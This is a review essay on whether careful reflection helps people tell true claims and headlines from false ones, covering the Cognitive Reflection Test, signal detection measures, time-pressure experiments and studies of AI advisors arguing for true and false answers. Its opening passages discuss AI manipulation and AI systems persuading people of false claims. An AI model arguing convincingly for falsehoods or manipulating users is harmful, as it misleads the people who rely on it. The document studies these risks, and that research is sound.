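# Does careful thinking help people resist false arguments? Reflection, truth discernment and persuasion by AI

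## What would it mean for persuasion to favor truth, and how is discernment measured?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people believe or do by communicating with them. In argument, its most respected form, the persuader offers reasons and evidence and the listener weighs them, so any change of mind is partly the listener's own work. Psychologists have studied how well people weigh reasons and evidence, mostly by showing them true and false news headlines and asking which ones they believe. These studies have repeatedly found that people who think more analytically are better at telling true headlines from false ones. Newer experiments replace the headlines with an AI system that argues at length for both true and false claims, and it is not yet clear how many of the earlier findings apply there.

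Writers on manipulation usually defend argument because of how it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which honest and rational arguments lead people to endorse their new beliefs authentically. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, says that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's own scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny. The line between the two is hard to draw exactly. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that people often accept testimony from a source they trust, which bypasses conscious reasoning without being manipulative, and that charm and peer pressure can manipulate people without seeming to bypass reason.

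But these definitions describe a process, and a good process can end in a false belief. An honest advocate can argue sincerely for something untrue, and a listener can check the argument as carefully as they are able and still believe it. If argument is valuable because it respects the listener, it keeps that value in such cases. For argument to also improve what people believe, though, audiences who reason must accept true conclusions more readily than false ones.

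In the 2017 essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander takes a hopeful view of logical debate, calling it an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for the side that is right. An engaging documentary is a symmetric weapon, since a tobacco company can commission one as easily as a health institute can. But Alexander says the asymmetry holds only in ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and concedes that such conditions may never occur. Outside them, careful listeners might simply respond more to the quality of the arguments they hear, which would help whichever side has the better advocate, even if that side is wrong.

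### Truth advantage and truth discernment

Truth discernment and truth advantage are easy to confuse. Truth discernment is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones, and it can be measured without anyone arguing for the claims. Truth advantage is how much more an advocate shifts people's beliefs when arguing for a true claim than for a false one.

Suppose a reader rates claims from 0 to 100, giving true ones an average of 60 and false ones 40. The reader's discernment is the difference, 20 points. If advocates then argue for every claim and belief in each rises by 20 points, discernment stays at 20 and the truth advantage is zero, but the reader now leans toward believing the false claims instead of doubting them. If belief instead rises by 30 points for true claims and 20 for false ones, the truth advantage is 10 points and discernment grows to 30. The reader still believes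 the false claims more than before, so a truth advantage doesn't guarantee that persuasion reduces belief in them.

Measuring a truth advantage takes some care because people tend to believe true claims more to begin with, which leaves less room for their belief to rise. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested for this advantage with two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. In three of their four experiments, the advisor in the decisive conversation always argued against the participant's first answer, which was right about half the time. Both true and false arguments were therefore made to participants who initially disagreed, and the researchers could count how often each kind persuaded them.

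### Measuring how much people think

Most of this research rests on a distinction between intuition and deliberation. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) illustrates it with two tasks. Recognizing a math teacher who walks into the classroom is immediate and effortless. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places takes concentration, motivation and a learned rule, and no answer comes to mind beforehand. The interesting cases lie between these two, where the answer that comes to mind is wrong.

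Frederick built the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) from three problems of that sort. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind immediately, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x is five cents. The algebra is easy, but people have to doubt "ten cents" enough to check it.

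Frederick had decent evidence that people go wrong in this way and not because they are unable to solve the problem. On some answer sheets, people had crossed out "10 cents" and written "5 cents", but never the reverse. People who answered ten cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered five guessed 62%, presumably because the wrong answer had tempted them too. Respondents also did far better on a similar problem with no tempting wrong answer (a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel). Of 3,428 respondents, most of them American college students, 33% solved none of the three problems and 17% solved all of them.

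The CRT may just be a short math test. For that reason, *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a study of training against clickbait, uses word problems instead of the original CRT. One asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second. The answer is second place, but most people initially think of first place. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), including Frederick, found in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* that the CRT predicts many beliefs, preferences and judgments better than more typical math tests. They attribute all of that advantage to reflection, and show that items without any math can measure reflection.

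A score is still only indirect evidence of how someone reasoned. In *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023), 201 people thought aloud while they worked through a verbal version of the test. Most correct answers involved reflection and most of the tempting wrong answers did not, but some people reflected and still gave the tempting answer, while others had a correct first impression and didn't need to reflect.

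The other common measures are questionnaires. Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. The version Frederick used has 18 statements, such as "the notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me". Its correlation with the CRT was only 0.22 among the 944 people who took both tests. Enjoying thought is fairly different from catching one's own mistakes, so a finding about one may not apply to the other. Actively open-minded thinking is the willingness to weigh evidence that goes against one's own beliefs. Researchers measure it separately because a person can love thinking but use it only to defend what they already believe. Unlike the CRT, both questionnaires depend on people describing themselves accurately.

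### The headline task

In the standard test of truth discernment, participants see a series of news headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers have found false, often laid out like Facebook posts with a picture and a source. They rate how accurate each one is, typically from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"), or say whether it is accurate, yes or no. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles that used this design, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. The average participant judged about 20 items.

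Researchers usually pretest political headlines to establish which party each one favors. A headline that favors Republicans is then concordant for a Republican reader and discordant for a Democrat.

Pfänder and Altay compute discernment by subtracting the average rating of false news from the average rating of true news. They also compute skepticism bias, which compares how far ratings of true news fall below the top of the scale with how far ratings of false news rise above the bottom. Discernment was large, at 1.12 standard deviations. Participants also erred toward doubt, as they were somewhat better at recognizing false news than true news, by 0.32 standard deviations. They were much more skeptical of news that conflicted with their politics than of news that agreed with it, but Pfänder and Altay found no clear difference in how well they told true from false. A study that measured only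 belief in false headlines could not have separated discernment from skepticism.

Scores also depend on which headlines the researchers pick. If the false ones are absurd, almost anybody will look discerning. And headlines are claims with little or no supporting argument, so the task measures how people judge claims when no one is trying to persuade them.

### Separating discernment from suspicion

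Response bias is a general tendency to call claims true, or to call them false, regardless of whether they are true. Anything that makes people warier will lower their belief in false headlines, which looks like an improvement even if their belief in true headlines falls just as much. Subtracting average belief in false headlines from average belief in true ones only partly corrects for this.

Suppose reader A accepts 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, while reader B accepts 50% of true headlines and 10% of false ones. The difference is 40 percentage points for both, and on an even mix of true and false headlines both are right 70% of the time. Are they equally good at telling true from false?

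Signal detection theory, a mathematical framework from research on perception, offers one way to measure discernment. It assumes that each headline gives the reader a stronger or weaker impression of being true. These impressions follow a bell curve for false headlines and another of the same width, centered higher, for true headlines. The reader accepts any headline whose impression is above a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The response bias index, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those centers.

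Neither quantity is visible directly, but both follow from the acceptance rates. Let H be the share of true headlines the reader accepts (hits) and FA the share of false ones (false alarms), and let z be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. Put the center of the false curve at 0, the center of the true curve at d′ and the threshold at k. Then z(FA) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second leaves d′ alone, and adding them gives the threshold's distance from the midpoint, k − d′/2, once the sum has been halved and its sign reversed:

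d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

A positive c means a lean toward "false", a negative c a lean toward "true". For the two readers:

| | Accepts true | Accepts false | Simple difference | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.52 − (−0.52) = 1.05 | 0 |
| Reader B | 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 | 0.64 |

So B is better than A at telling true headlines from false ones, but also more suspicious, which hides some of that skill. If B accepted 30% of false headlines, as A does, and had the same sensitivity as before, B would accept about 78% of the true ones, compared with A's 70%.

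Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show that the problem is worse with rating scales. They model readers whose two curves always sit exactly one standard deviation apart, and change only how the readers use a seven-point scale. True headlines average 0.997 points more than false ones when readers spread their ratings over the whole scale, 1.184 more when they are stricter, and 2.180 more when they mostly give ones and sevens. The usual score more than doubles even though discernment stays the same. Higham and colleagues instead recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hits against false alarms at every possible cut-off on the scale. In their model, this area barely changes across the three cases.

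This is a problem for studies that report only a modest gain in mean ratings, but it doesn't invalidate the whole literature. Pfänder and Altay had to use averages for their main analysis, but where they could get the raw data, their main findings also held with d′ and c. However, d′ assumes bell curves of equal width, which researchers can't check with yes-or-no answers. Researchers who start from a rating scale also have to choose which ratings count as acceptance. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, for instance, counts any rating from six to ten.

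### What different studies can show

Even with a decent measure of discernment, studies linking reflection to accuracy don't all support the same claim. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 634 people, nearly all students at Chilean universities, judged 32 headlines about COVID-19 and took a version of the CRT. People with higher CRT scores had somewhat higher d′ (a correlation of 0.18), while c was essentially unrelated to the score. Because the CRT score measures a trait, this result shows that reflective people separate true from false better, but not that reflecting is the cause, since they may also know more or have had more schooling.

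The same participants judged half of the headlines while holding a five-digit number in memory, which should interfere with deliberation. It made no detectable difference, with a d′ of 2.76 with the number and 2.78 without. Puebla and colleagues are cautious about concluding that deliberating over a headline does nothing and that the trait matters for some other reason. Their participants found the headlines easy, wrongly accepting only about 9% of the false ones, and distraction has little effect on a task that takes little thought. It is also uncertain how much deliberation the memory task prevented. Still, an experiment that succeeds in manipulating deliberation can show that thinking harder about a judgment changes it, which a correlation with a test score cannot show.

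Neither design involves anyone trying to change the participant's mind. Studying who resists persuasion requires a moderator of persuasion, a characteristic that changes the size of a persuasive effect. Jones and colleagues report one in their AI experiments, where participants one standard deviation higher in need for cognition were about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. The estimate adjusts for whether the advisor was right, so it describes resistance to persuasion in general.

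General resistance to persuasion is not obviously good. Suppose an argument moves unreflective listeners by 20 points whether its conclusion is true or false. If reflective listeners move by 10 points either way, they are harder to persuade but no better at telling true from false. If they move by 20 points for true conclusions and 10 for false ones, reflection has produced a truth advantage. They might also move by 30 points for whichever conclusion has the more skilful advocate, which would mean reflection has increased the effect of skill. These cases can't be distinguished by an average over true and false claims. A study has to vary whether the advocate is right and test whether the gap in persuasion between true and false conclusions is wider among listeners who reflect more. It also has to vary the advocate's skill to detect the last possibility.

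## Do analytic thinkers tell true headlines from false ones better?

People who score higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) are usually better at telling true headlines from false ones, but the difference is small compared with how well most people do anyway.

In the meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, 298 of the 303 estimates of discernment were positive. Because a few excellent judges could produce good averages, the two researchers also scored 42,074 participants individually. About 80% of them rated true news higher than false news, and 59% doubted true news more than they believed false news. The format may explain some of this doubt, since participants were more skeptical of headlines with a picture than of plain text.

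Pfänder and Altay worry about doubt of true news because people encounter far more true news than false. Rejecting true stories could therefore make people's beliefs less accurate than accepting an occasional false one would. Reflection would be especially useful if reflective people believed more true news, but they differ from others mostly in believing less false news.

### Reflection and political headlines

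In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), the psychologists Pennycook and Rand tested two opposite predictions. The legal scholar Dan Kahan had argued that people use their reasoning to defend their political side. If so, analytic thinkers should be more likely to believe false headlines that favor their side, because they are better at finding reasons to believe them. But if people believe false headlines because they don't stop to think, analytic thinkers should believe fewer of them, whichever side the headlines favor.

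In the first study, 802 Americans rated 15 true and 15 false headlines in January 2017. The participants were recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A third of the headlines favored Democrats, a third favored Republicans and a third were not about politics. Participants then took a seven-question CRT and said whether they would choose Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump as president. The second study used a similar procedure with 2,644 people and 24 political headlines, 11 of them new.

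The table shows how CRT scores correlated with belief in the political headlines.

| | Concordant, false | Concordant, true | Discordant, false | Discordant, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Clinton supporters | −0.25 | 0.13 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| Study 1, Trump supporters | −0.08 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| Study 2, Clinton supporters | −0.20 | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Study 2, Trump supporters | −0.14 | 0.04 | −0.17 | −0.01 |

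All the correlations for false headlines are negative, including those for headlines that suited the reader's side, though the −0.08 for Trump supporters in the first study is too small to distinguish from zero. These results don't suggest that reflective people reason their way into believing false headlines that suit their side. They believed true headlines at most slightly more than other people did.

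The correlation between CRT score and discernment over all headlines was 0.27 in the first study and 0.22 in the second. If both scores roughly follow a bell curve, then in a random pair of participants, the one with the higher CRT score is also the better judge of headlines about 59% of the time in the first study and 57% in the second, compared with 50% by chance. Adjusting for age, gender, education and conservatism lowered the correlations slightly, to 0.22 and 0.19. In the first study, leaving out headlines that participants had seen before gave a correlation of 0.24.

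Pennycook and Rand also found that participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines fit their politics than when they didn't, which is surprising if partisanship blinds people. But this result probably shouldn't count for much, because Pfänder and Altay found no clear difference when they pooled 31 samples.

### What reflective readers notice

To find out what the reflective participants were noticing, Pennycook and Rand compared headlines instead of people. A separate group had rated how likely each headline was to be true, from 1 to 7. For each of 44 political headlines, the researchers then calculated the correlation between CRT score and belief, separately for Clinton and Trump supporters.

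Reflective people were less likely than others to believe headlines that the separate group found unlikely, and more likely to believe those it found likely. The relationship between a headline's plausibility and its CRT correlation was 0.80 among Clinton supporters and 0.82 among Trump supporters. How much a headline favored one party made no significant difference.

We would expect this if careful readers consider whether a story is plausible. But plausibility was an unusually good guide to truth in these studies. Pennycook and Rand point out that people who fabricate news want it to spread, and that this tends to make it implausible. Plausibility is a much worse guide when someone has written a false claim to be believable.

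These headlines provide little evidence about that case, because few of them were highly plausible. Among those above the middle of the scale, the relationship was weak (0.30) and not statistically significant. Reflective readers might recognize a plausible falsehood as false, or they might believe it more than others do. Pennycook and Rand expect them to disregard plausibility where it misleads, and cite research in which high scorers did so on logic problems with valid but implausible conclusions. However, readers can check the conclusion of a logic problem using only the problem itself, which they can rarely do with a headline.

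Most of the studies that Pfänder and Altay pooled took their false headlines from fact-checking websites. Three papers, with 10,170 American participants, instead used headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them. Discernment was lower in these studies, and participants were more prone to believe false news than to doubt true news. Studies that use fact-checked headlines may therefore overstate how discerning and how suspicious people are with everyday news.

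### Headlines that mislead without being false

*Beyond "fake news"* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) used somewhat harder material, adding hyperpartisan headlines, which report real events in a biased or misleading way. According to one, Trump had said stupid things on Fox and prosecutors were using them against him within two hours. The headline left out what Trump had admitted, which was that his former lawyer had worked to protect him from accusations of an affair.

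The 1,973 participants each saw ten true, ten false and ten hyperpartisan headlines, without sources. Roughly half said whether each headline described a real event "in an accurate and unbiased way". The others said whether they would share it.

Again, more reflective people did not believe more of the misleading headlines that favored their side. Ross and colleagues calculated eight correlations between reflection and belief in such headlines, covering false and hyperpartisan headlines, supporters of each party and two samples. All eight were negative, though three were too weak to be statistically significant. Two of those three were for Democrats judging hyperpartisan headlines that favored Democrats (−0.04 and −0.10), so reflection seems to have done little to protect Democrats from slanted coverage they liked.

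The results for Republicans are more mixed. In one of the samples, reflective Republicans were more likely than other Republicans to believe true headlines that favored their party (0.22), but less likely to believe true headlines that favored Democrats (−0.21). They were still better at telling true pro-Democratic headlines from false ones, because they rejected the false ones even more strongly (−0.50). In signal detection terms, they showed both better discernment and more suspicion of the other side's news. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* treats "myside bias", the tendency to favor claims that suit one's own side, as a separate factor in belief in misinformation. Ross and colleagues did not design their study to compare the parties. They suggest several explanations, including their choice of headlines and stronger motivated reasoning among analytic conservatives.

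One sample came from Mechanical Turk and the other from Lucid, a survey provider that matches its participants to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. CRT scores correlated more strongly with telling true headlines from false ones on Mechanical Turk (0.32 to 0.42) than on Lucid (0.15 to 0.30). If two participants were picked at random from the same sample, the one with the higher CRT score would be the better judge 60 to 64% of the time on Mechanical Turk and 55 to 60% of the time on Lucid.

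Studies that recruit only from Mechanical Turk may therefore overstate how much reflection matters for the general public. But the Lucid participants also did much worse on the CRT and their scores varied less, which limits how well the test could predict their judgments. Pennycook and Rand add that a nationally representative sample may not be the right one, because the relevant judgments of false news are those of people who often use the internet and social media.

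People who judged headlines more accurately were not always better at choosing which ones to share. On Mechanical Turk, people with higher CRT scores were less willing to share false headlines, but in most cases they were also less willing to share true ones. Among Republicans in both samples, CRT scores were only weakly related to a preference for sharing true headlines over false ones. Reflective people may share fewer false headlines partly because they are reluctant to post about politics.

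### Other countries and health claims

The association also holds outside American politics. In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (2023), Arechar, Allen and colleagues asked 8,527 social media users to rate ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. Higher CRT scores predicted better discernment in every country. On average, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the CRT had a 3.4 percentage point wider gap between their ratings of true and false headlines, after adjusting for age, sex, education and socio-economic status.

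Discernment differs by 6.8 points between a fairly high scorer, one standard deviation above the average, and a fairly low scorer, one standard deviation below it. Discernment adds together a person's gains on true and false headlines, so the difference in accuracy is half as large, 3.4 points. If participants had answered yes or no instead of using a scale, the high scorer would have judged about 0.7 more headlines correctly out of 20.

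People who said they cared about accuracy when sharing content had a larger advantage, of 4.9 points of discernment per standard deviation. Participants in India believed the false headlines more than twice as much as those in the United Kingdom. Le Foll, Leung and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on Arechar et al.'s (2023) "Understanding and Combatting Misinformation"*, reran the analysis and found many of the statistical results robust, but had trouble comparing the article with its preregistration, the plan that researchers file in advance. Arechar and colleagues do say that the CRT was the only one of their 20 individual differences they had planned to examine.

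Need for cognition has given less consistent results. George (2025), in *Political affiliation or need for cognition?*, showed each of 508 Americans ten social media posts about health, such as an advertisement for a supplement that supposedly cured diabetes. Participants judged 66% of the posts correctly. People with a high need for cognition were right more often than those with a low need, by 69% to 61% on one set of posts and 72% to 62% on the other, or about one more correct answer in ten. Need for cognition was a stronger predictor than political affiliation, although neither made a significant difference for half of the 20 posts.

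At least part of the advantage of people with a high need for cognition must be discernment rather than general suspicion. Suspicion alone could have raised scores, because six in ten of these posts were false, and so were all seven posts on which need for cognition made a significant difference. But someone who calls more posts dishonest, regardless of whether they are true, gains on 60% of them and loses on 40%. To improve their score by 8 to 10 points this way, they would have to reject an extra 40 to 50% of all posts. On the seven posts, people with a high need for cognition called the post dishonest only 12 to 24 percentage points more often than the others did.

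The advantage nearly disappears in a larger study from Italy. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of 3,025 people to judge whether six headlines about the war in Ukraine, climate change or vaccination were real or fake. Need for cognition correlated with the number of correct answers at only 0.057. If we split these people into high and low groups as George did, the groups would differ by only two or three percentage points. Political orientation predicted the results better, and so did science-related populism, the belief that ordinary people know better than an academic elite.

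It is hard to say why the two studies differ so much. The tasks were about equally difficult, since the Italians got 70% of their headlines right. Weak measurement may be one reason, as George's need for cognition scale ended up with only two questions, and the other study's six headlines give only a rough idea of anyone's discernment. Enjoying thought may also have little to do with discernment once researchers account for ability. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* notes that some studies that did so found limited or inconsistent associations, whereas the evidence for analytic thinking more generally is robust.

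### Is reflection the cause?

None of these studies changed how much anyone reflected, so something else about high scorers could explain their better judgments. For example, they may pay more attention to the survey. Someone who clicks through without reading will fail the CRT and also give true and false headlines similar ratings, which creates a correlation between CRT scores and discernment even if reflection has no effect. Arechar and colleagues found that passing more attention checks predicted discernment slightly better than the CRT did. But inattention can't be the whole explanation. Pennycook and Rand got similar results when they counted tempting wrong answers on the CRT instead of correct ones, and people who answer at random don't favor the tempting answer.

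Skill with numbers could also explain why CRT scores predict discernment. In *The development of media truth discernment and fake news detection*, Lemaire, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave headlines and a short CRT to 432 adolescents aged 11 to 14 and 132 young adults. The 11-year-olds did not reliably rate true headlines as more accurate than false ones, but every older group did. Among people of the same age, discernment correlated at 0.23 with performance on problems that had a tempting wrong answer, but at only 0.10 with performance on similar problems that had none. This difference suggests that the CRT doesn't predict discernment just because it tests math.

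Lemaire and colleagues also estimated that about 70% of the improvement with age in rejecting false headlines goes along with better performance on the tempting problems. They found no such connection for believing true headlines, and suggest that general knowledge or media literacy may matter more for those. However, their analysis assumes that better reasoning leads to better discernment, so it can't demonstrate this. Older participants also know more about the world, which could explain some of the improvement, since all ages judged the same headlines.

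In the same experiment, participants had seen half of the headlines shortly beforehand. Participants of every age rated these as more accurate than new ones, and the increase was somewhat larger for false headlines. People who did well on the CRT were better at judging what the headlines claimed, but they were no less affected by repetition.

Belief in pseudoscience also predicted discernment much better than reflection did among the Chilean participants studied by Puebla and colleagues. Its correlation with sensitivity was −0.37, about twice as strong as the correlation for the CRT. The comparison is a little unfair, since believing pseudoscience is close to believing false headlines about health, but it suggests that people's existing beliefs matter at least as much as reflection.

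If a reflective disposition does lead to better discernment, it may be because high scorers stop and check stories that seem wrong. But they may also recognize false stories immediately, without deliberating about each headline, because they have read carefully for years and know what such stories look like.

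## Does making people deliberate improve their judgments?

To find out whether deliberation itself improves judgments, researchers have to change how much people think. When they rush people, judgments of headlines get slightly worse, so deliberation seems to help. But people get most headlines right even when rushed, and there is little evidence that asking them to think harder than they already do makes them more accurate.

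### Answering in a hurry, then at leisure

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, used the two-response paradigm, in which each participant judges the same headline twice. The participant first sees five dots in a four-by-four grid and has to remember the pattern. Then a headline appears, and they have seven seconds to say whether it accurately describes a real event. Deliberation takes time and working memory, so the deadline and the memory task should both interfere with it. The headline then appears again with no deadline or memory task, and the participant can change their answer.

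The main experiment had 1,012 participants from Mechanical Turk, who each judged 16 political headlines, half of them false. About 600 answered twice, and the rest answered once, without constraints. Another 623 people took part in a pretest with nonpolitical headlines.

People told true headlines from false ones better in their final answers than in their hurried ones. Discernment can be measured as the odds of accepting a true headline divided by the odds of accepting a false one, where the odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no". Having time to think multiplied this ratio by about 1.43 for political headlines and about 1.60 for the others (log-odds coefficients of 0.36 and 0.47).

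Suppose someone in a hurry accepts 60% of true political headlines and 30% of false ones. The odds of acceptance are 1.5 and 0.43, a ratio of 3.5. Time to think raises that ratio to about 5.0. If they still accept 60% of the true headlines, they now accept about 23% of the false ones.

After thinking, participants believed false headlines less, but their belief in true headlines stayed about the same. Their discernment therefore improved, but they also said "false" somewhat more often overall.

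Participants favored headlines that matched their politics about equally in their hurried and final answers. One account of motivated reasoning predicts that deliberation mainly helps people defend their political side, in which case the final answers should have shown a stronger preference. The coefficient for a change was 0.004 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.17). The experiment therefore rules out a large change in partisan bias, although the odds could still have shifted by 15 or 20%.

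Bago and colleagues included the group that answered only once, without time pressure, because a hurried first answer might influence the second. It apparently did, since people who first answered in a hurry ended up believing false discordant headlines more, and true ones less, than people who answered only once. Their final answers also distinguished less well between true and false non-political headlines. Comparing first and second answers therefore probably understates how much time to think helps.

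People in a hurry were less likely than the group that answered once to believe true headlines that favored the other party, which complicates the finding that deliberation leaves belief in true headlines unchanged. Time to think may help people accept unwelcome truths as well as reject falsehoods, though Bago and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

### How much a quick answer already gets right

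Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, used a deadline without a memory task. They asked 760 Americans to judge 32 political headlines, half of them true, and paid a small bonus for each correct judgment. Half of the participants had six seconds per headline, slightly less than the median of 6.9 seconds in a pilot study.

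Participants without a deadline judged 72.7% of the headlines correctly, compared with 69.6% for those with one, a difference of one headline in 32. Guessing would get 50% right, so the advantage over guessing was about 86% as large with a deadline as without one.

Under time pressure, d′, the signal detection measure of how well people tell true headlines from false ones, fell from 1.44 to 1.17, while their general tendency to answer "false" barely changed. Accuracy fell about equally for true and false headlines, whereas in the two-response experiment belief changed mainly for false ones. It is hard to say which result is more typical because the two teams used different headlines and only one used a memory task.

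Extra time did not change how much participants favored headlines that suited their politics. Participants were also much more likely to accept headlines that seemed familiar, and this tendency was slightly stronger without a deadline. Among people with unlimited time, high scorers on the CRT favored their own side a little more than low scorers did. This pattern was not clear under time pressure, but Sultan and colleagues could not establish that the deadline caused the difference.

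CRT scores predicted discernment about as well under time pressure as without it. In the experiment by Bago and colleagues, CRT scores also predicted discernment in the hurried answers, though more strongly in the final ones. If high scorers were better judges only because they stopped to check, a deadline should have removed most of their advantage, so much of what distinguishes reflective people seems to be in their first impressions.

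However, people who answer in a hurry may still deliberate. A fast reader can finish a headline in three seconds and spend the other three or four thinking about it. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, which used the same method in two experiments, acknowledges that no established time limit or memory load rules out deliberation. Its second experiment therefore used a shorter deadline and a harder pattern than its first.

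For slow readers, the deadline may instead interfere with reading. Bago and colleagues set theirs at the average time that people in a separate pretest needed just to read a headline, so some participants may barely have finished. In their Chilean study, Puebla and colleagues used a memory task without a deadline and detected no effect on discernment. Some of the harm from time pressure may therefore come from careless reading rather than a lack of thought.

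*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026) limited reading time but not thinking time. For two weeks, 110 students at a German university received news items on their phones three times a day, soon after the BBC or the German broadcaster Tagesschau had published them. Each item appeared in its original form, as a paraphrase or as a false version, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and false versions. Half the time, at random, the item disappeared after seven seconds, but students had unlimited time to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5.

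Without the time limit, students rated true items 1.09 points higher than false ones. The limit reduced this gap by 0.27 points, or about a quarter, almost entirely because students believed the false items more. This is good evidence that haste worsens judgments outside online surveys too, even though nearly all the students were women and they learned after each rating whether the item was true. Shevchenko and colleagues suggest that students deliberated less under the limit. But students may also have missed the false details or been unable to go back and check them, because an item could include a headline and up to three sentences, which is a lot to read in seven seconds.

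### Asking people to reason or explain

Imposing a deadline shows what happens when people think less than usual. Advice to "think carefully" is useful only if people also benefit from thinking more than usual, and the evidence for that is weaker.

In *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook note that two older ways of encouraging analytic thinking, exposing people to ideas about rationality and printing problems in a hard-to-read font, have failed to replicate. They also warn that people who get a hint to be rational may give the answers they think the researchers want.

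In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) ran four experiments with 3,884 participants. They told some participants that many people believe reason leads to good decisions, and asked them to judge headlines by reason instead of emotion. They gave others the opposite instruction. Three of the experiments also had a control group that received neither instruction.

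People told to rely on emotion believed false headlines about 10% more than the control group did. Their average rating was 1.32 points above the bottom of a six-point scale, compared with 1.20 for the control group. Their belief in true headlines wasn't detectably different. Telling people to rely on reason didn't improve their discernment, which was practically the same as the control group's.

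One explanation is that participants were already reasoning about as much as was useful. When asked to rate how much they had used reason, from 1 to 5, the control group averaged 3.90, the reason group 4.14 and the emotion group 2.91. The emotion instructions evidently changed people's approach much more than the reason instructions did.

Even the effect of emotion is uncertain. The fourth experiment, the only one to recruit from Lucid, found no effect of either instruction. Its 1,175 participants also followed the instructions less closely than people in the earlier experiments. Martel and colleagues concede that their instructions were heavy-handed, so people may have rated false headlines more generously because they thought they were supposed to. They also decided to pool the four experiments only after running them.

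Asking people to explain their judgments is a more demanding way to make them reflect. *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports on three studies by psychologist Shane Littrell and two colleagues. Participants rated statements, explained in writing what each one meant and why they had given it that rating, and then rated it again.

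After explaining their ratings, people found "pseudo-profound bullshit", vague statements that only sound deep, less profound than before. But explaining had no detectable effect on how people rated false scientific statements that used technical language, or false news headlines. The two headline experiments had only 130 and 112 participants, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Sultan and colleagues found. Still, the result suggests that writing an explanation does not have a large effect on how people rate false headlines.

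Littrell's explanation is that reflection helps when people have relevant knowledge or a statement is obviously suspicious, but judging technical claims or news often takes knowledge people lack. The task may also have prompted the wrong kind of reflection, since people who have to justify a rating may look for reasons to keep it. Littrell suggests that asking people why a claim might be wrong could work better.

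Slowing people down may still help outside experiments. Survey participants are asked to judge each headline, so they probably give it some thought, while someone scrolling through social media may give it none. Reminders to consider accuracy are meant to close this gap.

### From headlines to longer texts

Most of these experiments used false claims that few people believed. Bago and colleagues acknowledge that belief in false headlines was low in their 2020 experiment, and that their sample may not have included the people most susceptible to misinformation. If most participants can reject a story within seven seconds, further thought can correct few errors. But the reading limit still made a difference in the German study, where the false items were more believable, with an average rating of 2.63 out of 5, so haste doesn't only affect judgments of absurd stories.

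But thinking about a headline for a few seconds is very different from evaluating an argument. Bago, Rand and Pennycook came closer to studying how people evaluate arguments when they used the two-response method with longer texts, and deliberation helped less consistently.

In their research on conspiracy theories, Bago and colleagues showed people three kinds of explanation for events such as the death of Princess Diana. One kind gave the official account, another described a conspiracy, and the third only raised doubts about the official account, for instance by asking why Diana's journey to the hospital took so long. As before, some participants had to answer under a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, and others had no constraints.

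The first study, with 1,028 participants and well-known theories, found that people who were free to deliberate were no better at telling official accounts from conspiratorial ones. The second, with 1,000 participants, used less familiar theories and a stricter deadline. In that study, deliberation widened the gap in belief between official and conspiratorial explanations by 0.16 standard deviations. People who were very prone or very resistant to conspiratorial thinking improved most, and those in between did not detectably benefit.

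Even this small benefit depends on which answers are compared. When the researchers compared each person's first and second answers, they found an improvement in the first study but not in the second. People who were free to deliberate also did not do better overall, in either study, against texts that only raised doubts about the official account. Those texts are perhaps the most like skilful persuasion, since they cite apparent evidence without proposing an alternative that a reader could find implausible.

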